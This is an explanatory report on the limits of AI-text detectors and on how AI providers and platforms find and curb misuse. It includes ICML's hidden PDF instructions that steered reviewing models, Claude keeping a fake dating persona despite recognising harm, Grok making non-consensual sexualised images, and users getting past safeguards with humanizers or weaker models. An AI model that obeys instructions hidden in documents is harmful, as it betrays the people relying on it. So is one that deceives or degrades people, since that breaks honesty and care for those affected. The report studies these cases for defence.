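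A detector's default cut-off may also be useless. *Who Writes What* (2025) reports that GLTR, a free detector that measures how predictable each word is, wrongly flagged 99.3% of human texts at a cut-off of 0.5 and 0.05% at 0.95. Its AUROC is the same at both cut-offs, because moving the cut-off doesn't change how the detector ranks the texts.

Researchers often choose the cut-off that gives the largest gap between the true and false positive rates. This gives a percentage point of false accusations the same weight as a percentage point of missed cheating, which few universities would accept. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose starting from a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate that the institution will tolerate.

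1. The institution sets the cap before anyone looks at a suspicious text.
2. It collects texts that people certainly wrote, of the same kind and length as the ones it will check, and runs them through the detector.
3. It sorts the scores. With 2,000 human texts and a cap of 0.5%, at most 10 may be flagged, so the cut-off goes just above the eleventh-highest score.
4. It checks the result on a second set of human texts, because the cut-off was fitted to the first set. It also generates some machine texts from the same assignments to see how many the detector catches.

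Jabarian and Imas tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages and matching machine-written ones. Only Pangram could keep the share of human passages wrongly flagged to 0.5% or less without losing much of its ability to catch machine text. The best cut-off for separating human from machine text ranged from 0.002 for restaurant reviews to 1.000 for novels, so a cut-off chosen for one kind of writing may be quite wrong for another.

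When a product gives labels instead of an adjustable score, the institution still has to decide which labels count as a flag. In the admissions study, counting Pangram's "mixed" labels as well as its "AI" ones raised the share of applicants wrongly flagged from at most 0.5% a year to between 6% and 12%.

### Testing a detector on local writing

*RAID* (2024), a large benchmark, found that trained classifiers often flagged over 10% of human texts at common cut-offs. It recommends calibrating open-source classifiers on human writing from the field where people will use them. A university's best source is its own archive of essays from before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Private essays are also better than published ones because the detector's developer may have used published essays for training.

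Verifying a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 takes a lot of essays. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no false flags in n independent essays would be 0.999^n. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

A university needs to test a detector on about 3,000 human essays with no false flags before it can say, with 95% confidence, that the false-flag rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one false flag it needs about 4,700 essays, and with two about 6,300. A detector has to be considerably better than the target to pass reliably, because even one with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would get through 3,000 essays without a false flag only about 74% of the time.

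As a rule of thumb, if a detector makes no errors on n texts, its true error rate could still be as high as 3/n. A school that tests a detector on 300 old essays and finds no errors can therefore rule out an error rate above 1%, but not lower rates. Several essays by one student are also weaker evidence than the same number by different students, because a style that triggers the detector once may do so again.

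A university should prepare files the same way in the test as in real use. When the admissions researchers removed headers, essay questions and formatting marks from their files, 1,015 labels changed, 865 of them from AI to non-AI. A test on old essays can't show how the detector treats people who have since picked up a chatbot's phrasing. The university should also repeat the test when the detector changes, and get legal advice before it uploads students' work to an outside company.

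A detector can have an acceptable false positive rate overall but a bad one for a minority. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 essays are by students writing in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags three of those and none of the others. The overall rate is 0.1%, but the rate for that group is 2%.

### Writers who are more likely to be wrongly flagged

In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays from a Chinese education forum. The essays were written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of them as AI-generated, compared with 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

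The detectors probably misclassified the TOEFL essays because their wording was simple and predictable. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the essays' vocabulary, the false positive rate fell to 12%. When they had it simplify the American essays, the false positive rate for that group rose to 57%. The samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2, which was then four years old.

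Later tests have had mixed results. The admissions study found no evidence that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or people who had taken an English test, more often than others. This is encouraging, though applicants to a competitive master's programme probably write better English than many language learners. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants, compared with 39% of domestic ones. That gap alone doesn't show bias, since international applicants may have used AI more. Measuring bias requires texts known to have been written without AI.

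*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers wrote between 2018 and 2022. At the detectors' standard settings, false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple test of word ranks, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25% and RADAR at 88%. Editing by a native speaker made some detectors more likely to flag the text and others less likely. The study shows that the problem Liang and colleagues found depends heavily on which detector an institution picks, but it can't show how large the bias is because it had no comparison group of native writers.

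Detectors may wrongly flag autistic writers, as well as non-native speakers, more often than others. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports results from running OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. The difference is small, the detector is old, and the researchers couldn't confirm who was autistic. Still, newer detectors shouldn't be assumed free of the problem without testing.

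### When a person and a model both wrote the text

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, took 642 abstracts of published papers and had a Google model rewrite them or write new ones. The table shows the share that two commercial detectors flagged among papers from 2023 to 2025.

| Version | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Published abstract | 15% | 9% |
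| Model rewrote the abstract | 80% | 49% |
| Model wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 85% |

Some flags in the first row may be correct, because the papers' authors may have used AI. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 published abstracts from 2013 to 2015. By the rule of thumb, this is consistent with a false positive rate of up to about 1%.

Karr and colleagues present the rewritten abstracts as a stand-in for permitted editing, which is generous, since they asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to correct the grammar. The detectors were reacting to words that a model had chosen. But the score can't show who did the research or thought of the argument, which is usually what a teacher wants to know. Highlighted sentences also can't reliably show which parts the model wrote. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports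 that detectors do poorly on short segments, on text that switches often between human and machine authorship, and on machine sentences that people have edited.

Using a model is misconduct only if it breaks a rule that applied to the person. In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two rules for its reviewers: one banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their reviews. A reviewer who wrote an honest assessment and had a chatbot tidy the English would have broken the first rule but not the second. Deceit requires a further act, such as falsely declaring that no AI was involved. A student who gets permitted help and says so has done nothing wrong, even if a detector correctly flags every paragraph.

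### Estimating the share of machine text in a collection

Someone who wants to know how common machine writing is doesn't need to know which texts are machine-made. In the first column of the table of 10,000 essays, the detector flagged 890, or 8.9%. Subtracting the false positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates recovers the true share:

(0.089 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01) = 0.10.

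The answer is right even though 90 of the flags are wrong and the detector missed 200 machine-made essays, but it depends on knowing the detector's error rates for these particular essays. If the false positive rate were really 3%, the same 890 flags would mean a share of 7.7%, and running the detector on more essays wouldn't fix the mistake. Published estimates often don't correct for detector errors. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) lists three recent estimates for the web, of which one corrected for false positives and none for missed machine text.

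The best-known case is the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes its peer reviews. Emi, who works for Pangram, ran the company's EditLens detector on all of them and found that 15,899 reviews, or 21%, were fully AI-generated. More than half showed some AI involvement. As a check, Emi ran EditLens on the conference's 2022 reviews, which were written before ChatGPT's release, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated.

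Pangram sells detectors, so it had an interest in a striking result, but the 2022 check makes false alarms on purely human reviews unlikely to explain it. Even a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would account for at most 76 of the 15,899 flagged reviews. The boundary between a generated review and a polished one is much less certain. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared EditLens with its own detector, which uses the meaning of a review, on reviews of about 600 papers from the same conference.

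| Detector | Fully AI-generated | Human, refined by AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

Nobody knows whether Sem-Detect or EditLens is closer to the truth. Their results broadly agree that more than half of the reviews involved AI. But of the reviews that EditLens classified as fully generated, Sem-Detect must have put more than three quarters in another category. ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar, but having it write a whole review could breach the conference's code of ethics. The results therefore differ most on whether AI wrote the whole review or only helped with it, which is the distinction that would decide a disciplinary case.

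The labels are still useful for research. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) used them to study 8,015 papers that had received both fully AI-generated reviews and reviews with human involvement. Average scores from the reviews with human involvement predicted acceptance better, with an AUROC of 0.82 versus 0.71. Some wrong labels would probably make that comparison less precise, but they wouldn't damage any reviewer's reputation.

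Comparisons between years need care too. *The AI Review Lottery* (2024) estimated that 15.8% of ICLR's 2024 reviews were AI-assisted, after subtracting GPTZero's false positive rate on reviews from 2018 to 2023. It didn't correct for AI-assisted reviews that GPTZero missed, so the true share was probably higher. Comparing this estimate with the 21% for 2026 would understate the growth in AI use, because the 2026 figure counts only fully generated reviews.

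### What should happen after a flag

An investigator should look for evidence that doesn't come from a detector, such as drafts, the document's edit history, invented references, or supervised writing by the same person. In the example where one essay in 100 is machine-made, the odds that a flagged essay is machine-made are 80 to 99, or a probability of 45%. Suppose the edit history shows the whole essay arriving in one paste, and this is six times as common for machine-made essays as for honest ones. The probability then rises to 83%. If the history instead shows hours of gradual writing, and this is twelve times as common for honest essays, the probability falls from 45% to 6%. These ratios are invented, and a missing history should count for little, since some people write offline or in another program.

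A second detector's agreement is weaker corroboration than it seems, because detectors can make the same mistakes. In Liang and colleagues' study, all seven detectors wrongly flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. If their mistakes had been independent, all seven would have agreed on about three at most.

The two conferences handled corroboration differently. ICLR ran two detectors on every review and told its area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely generated. The chairs treated this as one sign of low quality, and ICLR did not penalise reviewers who had help with the writing but made sound judgements. This avoids much of the argument about authorship, because a careless review is a problem whether a person or a model wrote it.

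*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers, instead of using ordinary detectors, hid instructions in each paper's PDF telling a language model to include two phrases in the review. The phrases were drawn at random from a list of 170,000. A person checked every match, and the organisers acted only against reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 1 in 10,000. The method caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and ICML rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. A match is far stronger evidence than a style score, because the organisers knew the odds of a coincidence from how they had drawn the phrases. But the method catches only careless people, and the rejections also hurt co-authors who may have done nothing wrong.

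The accused person should learn which rule they may have broken, which passages are in question, and what other evidence there is. They also need the detector's name and version, the score, the cut-off and the false positive rate from local tests. Without these details, they can only deny the accusation.

A student whose essay is flagged should have time to collect drafts and explain how they wrote it. They could also submit earlier writing that is certainly their own. If the detector flags that too, the original flag is very weak evidence. A conversation about the essay can help, but some honest students explain themselves badly under pressure, and someone who has studied a generated essay may discuss it well.

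*Decision and appeal.* Someone other than the accuser should decide the case and give written reasons, and someone who had no part in that decision should hear any appeal. ICLR offered an appeal to authors whose papers it rejected for citing publications that didn't exist. At least three people had already checked each of those papers, because the software used to find false references made many mistakes, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. An appeal is even more important when the accusation rests on a style score, which is much harder to verify than an invented reference.

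### Whether to ban detector evidence from discipline

Liang and colleagues strongly cautioned against using detectors in education at all, especially for non-native speakers. The accused can't examine a detector's evidence, which is one reason to ban detectors from disciplinary cases. Chambers and Kelley point out that plagiarism software can show the source a student copied, but an AI detector can't. A rule that a score must never be the only evidence may also fail in practice, because a teacher who has seen "98%" may interpret the other evidence to fit that score.

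Detectors may also get the wrong people punished. Karr and colleagues ran their machine-written abstracts through a "humanizer", software that rewrites text to avoid detection, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged no more than about 4% of them. A student who openly had a chatbot improve their prose would then be more likely to be flagged than one who had it write everything and paid to hide it. Jabarian and Imas found Pangram largely unaffected by a different humanizer in 2025, so the result depends on which detector and humanizer are used and may change from year to year.

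The argument for limited use is that readers act on their own suspicions even without a detector. The admissions office in the study didn't screen essays for AI use. In an experiment, five of its staff distinguished AI-written essays from human ones with an AUROC of only 0.70, and they gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written. In real admissions, each AI-written essay was associated with a fall of about 1.5 percentage points in an applicant's chance of a place, after the researchers adjusted for other differences. Nobody told these applicants that they were under suspicion or asked for their side. A ban on detectors would leave this guessing in place, while a well-tested detector could clear some of the people whom readers wrongly suspect.

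Jabarian and Imas recommend a strict cap on false positives in education, even though more machine-written text will then go undetected. Under such a cap, a flag is a reasonable ground for asking a student about an essay, but a penalty also requires independent evidence. An institution that can't test its detector on several thousand local texts, or can't offer a proper hearing, would do better to keep the scores out of disciplinary decisions.

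## Finding and stopping misuse after release

A detector can show that a machine probably wrote a post, but many people post machine-written text for honest reasons. To find abuse, a company also needs to know who is producing the material, how much of it there is and what they use it for. Providers and online platforms each hold part of that information.

### What each company can see

A provider sees the requests and the model's answers, unless it has agreed not to store them. It also knows how an account signed up and paid, where its traffic comes from, and whether hundreds of accounts are sending the same instructions. A platform sees the finished posts, which accounts share them and when, and what other users report.

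Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that AI providers and social media sites see different stages of influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway opinion. A provider may see operators while they are still choosing targets and drafting posts, but it loses sight of the operation once it goes live. A social media site usually first sees an operation when its posts are already circulating.

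Even a provider that can read every conversation may not recognise a fraud. In April 2026 Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 fake profiles on over 20 dating apps. In two weeks these profiles sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users, who had to buy credits to keep talking. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and no single exchange revealed that the apps advertised their members as human. In a few conversations the model's reasoning did refer to the harm, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but its replies stayed in character.

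Content detectors can miss an operation entirely when people wrote much of its material. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that the operators had copied 34 of them from elsewhere, often from real academics. Such a detector would have correctly labelled most of these as human-written. The operators had used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site, and those posts led OpenAI's investigators to the rest of the operation.

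### From the usage policy to a ban

Enforcement starts with a usage policy, which bans certain uses and becomes binding through the terms of service or the model's licence. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Twenty-six policies explicitly banned misinformation and 26 banned harassment, but only seven mentioned weapons and four plagiarism. Anthropic's policy had 69 restrictions and OpenAI's had 46. These figures date from April 2024, and a longer list doesn't mean stricter enforcement. Klyman found that developers rarely disclosed how they enforced their policies. A licence can also forbid certain uses of an open-weight model, but the developer can't stop a violator by closing an account.

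Next, automated classifiers scan requests and answers, and Anthropic also uses probes, which check the model's internal activations for warning signs. Screening has the same base-rate problem as essay detection, but worse. Suppose a provider screens 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are abusive, with a classifier that catches 90% of abuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else. The classifier would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. Checking them at five minutes each would take more than 100 full-time reviewers. Grouping flags by account helps, since most honest customers won't trigger the classifier fifty times in a week, though a security researcher might.

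Human investigators then work out what the person was doing and, where the evidence allows, who they are. In the process described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company next bans the accounts, improves its safeguards, and shares its findings with governments and other companies. Some investigations start with a tip from outside the company. Researchers at All Eyes on Wagner, a project that tracks Russian influence, alerted Anthropic to an operation built around a radio station in the Central African Republic.

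Bans take effect quickly, but misuse can continue through other accounts. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse alone. When it closed nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to Alibaba, which was copying Claude's abilities through distillation, the traffic soon moved to a second set of accounts. In August 2026 OpenAI closed accounts and blocked new registrations in a case involving scammers in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* (2026). Bans can also affect innocent customers. One group of extortionists used an API key stolen from a legitimate company for about three weeks, and disabling the key would have cut off the company's access too.

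Sharing findings matters because abusers combine services from different companies. In the dating-app case, the studio used other companies' models to edit profile pictures and suggest replies for the human workers it had mixed in with the invented profiles. Anthropic passed its findings to those companies and gave Apple and Google details that could identify the apps in their stores.

### A network of fake newspapers

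The best-documented commercial operation in Anthropic's report began in mid-2025, when someone in France registered about 70 website addresses within ten weeks. Each site posed as a local newsroom with its own invented journalists and a matching account on X. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated faces, commented on the stories.

The operators used Claude to write articles and to rewrite real journalists' work with a political slant. They sometimes slanted the same story in opposite directions for different audiences. In every request, they specified the same output format, a fixed length and three or four internal links, so software could publish the result directly. The network eventually published at least 8,913 articles, roughly 127 per site, in about 20 languages.

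On 11 September 2025, several sites published nearly identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which real newsrooms don't do. The sites were among 70 that shared one hosting deployment, which tied them all to a single operator. Anthropic traced them to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Some 318 articles concerned Congo and usually took its government's side, but Anthropic couldn't establish who had paid for them and found no evidence that a government was directing the work.

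Anthropic banned the account and the organisation behind it, built new detection methods from the pattern, and published the deployment identifier with a sample of the sites. It considers this an early disruption because few real readers had engaged with the articles. But the report covers cases that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the network had already been running for months. The ban only ended the network's access to Claude, and it was up to other companies to remove the websites and X accounts.

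### What the threat reports can't show

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (content confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

| Operation | Reported by | What the operators ran | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| French agency's network | Anthropic | About 70 fake news sites | 2 |
| Malaysian election platform | Anthropic | About 1,000 fake X accounts | 2 |
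| International Burke Institute | OpenAI | A fake think tank and Telegram channels | Low 3 |
| Radio Lengo Songo | Anthropic | Daily content for a Central African radio station | 4 |
| "Dark Clark" | OpenAI | A fake research centre and planted news stories | 5 |

The operations that reached the most people relied on other people's audiences. "Dark Clark", which OpenAI exposed in October 2026, was the first category 5 operation the company had reported disrupting (Lautman, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*, 2026). Its Russian operators posed as education officials in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Polish media reported the story, and a member of the European Parliament responded. AI-made fakes were a minority of the work, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians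 and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their bosses, and in some of these they claimed credit for events they had nothing to do with.

An Iranian operation in the same disclosure used the model's writing more successfully. It pitched articles under the names of seven invented journalists, and OpenAI found nearly 100 of the articles in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operation's mass-produced social media comments attracted little attention.

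These reports are good evidence that particular operations happened, and outsiders have confirmed parts of several. But they reveal little about how common misuse is. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel ones it found. Neither company can count the operations it missed, so a rise in reported cases may reflect more misuse or better detection. The reports also can't establish how much more harm an operation did because of AI, since nobody observed the same operators working without it.

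Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models apart from one distillation case. That is mildly encouraging, but Fable 5 was public for only about two of the nine months covered.

The companies also choose which cases to publicise, and they have interests in what gets published. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes a Chinese-linked campaign claiming that AI data centres raise families' electricity bills. That account may be accurate, but OpenAI needs those data centres, and real residents make the same complaint. An independent body with access to a random sample of enforcement cases could show how representative the published ones are.

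### What platforms' rules cover

*Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the public rules of 40 popular social media platforms, collected between April and June 2025. Twenty-seven platforms explained how they govern AI-generated content. The other 13 had only general rules, which still apply to AI-generated content.

| Approach | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI material | 25 |
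| Ask for disclosure or add labels | 18 |
| Offer users controls, tools or education | 17 |
| Restrict the output of the platform's own AI tools | 14 |
| Limit earnings from AI material | 6 |
| Restrict AI material that breaks no other rule | 5 |

Applying existing rules makes sense for harassment or impersonation, which are just as harmful without AI. It works less well when a rule depends on what counts as AI-generated, because only nine platforms defined the term. TikTok's definition includes images, video or audio modified by machine learning, while Pixiv, a Japanese art site, includes only work made entirely or mostly by AI. An artist who used AI to clean up a background could therefore have to label the image on TikTok but not on Pixiv.

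Seventeen of the platforms offered their own generative tools, so the 14 in the table are most of the platforms that could restrict such tools. The study covers what platforms promise, which can differ greatly from what they enforce. Gao and colleagues cite an audit of X in which Qiwei Li and colleagues posted 50 AI-generated nude images and reported them. Within about a day, X had removed all 25 images reported as copyright violations, but after over three weeks it had removed none of the 25 reported as non-consensual nudity.

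### Grok's sexualised images

Grok is a chatbot from xAI, which also owned X at the time. In late December 2025, users began replying to photographs of women on X, asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or see-through clothing. Grok posted the results publicly. The same company ran the generator, saw the requests, hosted the images and received the complaints, so it had all the signals described above.

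The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had previously sued, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It took a random sample of 20,000 from 4.6 million images, classified them with the help of AI, and scaled up the result. About 65% of the sample was sexualised, with a random error of at most 1 percentage point. The estimate for children is less precise because it is based on only about 100 images in the sample. Random error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

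Definitions affect these counts more than sampling does. The group counted realistic images of people in underwear or swimwear, and did not establish how many began as photographs of real people who hadn't consented. The New York Times counted only sexualised images of women and found 1.8 million among 4.4 million images over nine days. Both numbers are very large, but neither measures how many people were victims.

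On 9 January 2026 X limited image generation through Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app stayed open to non-subscribers. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and that it would block such images in places where they were illegal. Reuters reporters then tested Grok with photographs of themselves and colleagues, telling it that the subjects did not consent. Grok still produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts, and in 29 of 43 attempts later in the month.

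Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January, and both restored access within about three weeks, after the company promised safeguards. Britain's regulator Ofcom opened an investigation on 12 January under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop on 16 January. The European Commission opened a case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices in February. X made its main changes before any of these investigations reached a decision, which suggests that it was responding to public anger and the threat of blocks and fines.

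### Removal duties and bans on undressing tools

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic AI-generated ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms that host users' content to act on complaints.

1. The person depicted, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image, states in good faith that they did not consent, and gives contact details.
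2. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of receiving a valid request.
3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies.

The Federal Trade Commission enforces the removal duty. If that duty had applied to the X audit, all 25 ignored reports would have been potential violations. But the act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so most pictures of women in AI-generated bikinis would not be covered. Removal is also slow compared with generation. At the average rate the campaign group estimated, Grok would have made about 545,000 more sexualised images in 48 hours.

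The act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest a removal request, and a platform is not liable if it removes lawful material in good faith. Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation expect platforms to delete images before checking the requests. President Trump told Congress in 2025 that he would use the law himself, which gave these groups some reason to worry. Giving posters a right to appeal after removal would reduce this risk without making victims wait.

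The EU's Digital Omnibus added a ban to the AI Act on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Companies must comply by 2 December 2026. The ban covers both apps sold for undressing people and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards. Breaking the AI Act's bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

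Neither law can stop an open model from running on someone's own computer. Businesses that support abusive sites are easier to reach. Gao and colleagues note that MrDeepFakes, the largest site for AI-generated pornography, closed in May 2025 after losing a critical service provider.

### The costs of monitoring and refusal

Investigating misuse involves surveillance, and the investigations show how much a provider can learn about its users. Anthropic attributed three Iranian operations partly because the operators repeatedly mentioned their workplaces and roles in conversation. A dissident or whistleblower might reveal the same details. In another case, Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, secretly forwarded its customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic's investigators found among them the live passwords of an engineer who had never chosen to use Claude.

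Most people whose work investigators examine may have done nothing dangerous. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. These figures don't show how often staff read ordinary customers' conversations. Providers could publish that number, and the number of bans they reversed on appeal, without helping abusers.

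*Refusals.* Klyman argues that strict enforcement can shut out researchers and limit beneficial uses. The best evidence comes from biology, where Anthropic has already had to loosen Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic concedes in its threat report that a classifier cannot reliably tell a drug developer from a toxin developer when both ask the same expert question. It concludes that only vetted users should get the most advanced biological help.

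The evidence is weaker for satire and art. Nine of the 30 policies in Klyman's study restricted political content, a rule that satire could easily break, but that doesn't show how many lawful cartoons or films the models refused. The case for refusal also depends on the request. A ban on undressing real people limits art very little, but satire would lose a great deal if models couldn't depict politicians.

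Some abusers move elsewhere when one service becomes stricter. Employees of the Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's model that they judged less protected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a returning Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators.

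This is evidence of movement between commercial services. It is weak evidence of how many people switch to open models, because a provider can't see what users do after they leave. Enforcement is still useful despite displacement, since Zhipu had to settle for a weaker Claude model. But a provider can't assume that harm has fallen as much as abuse on its own service.
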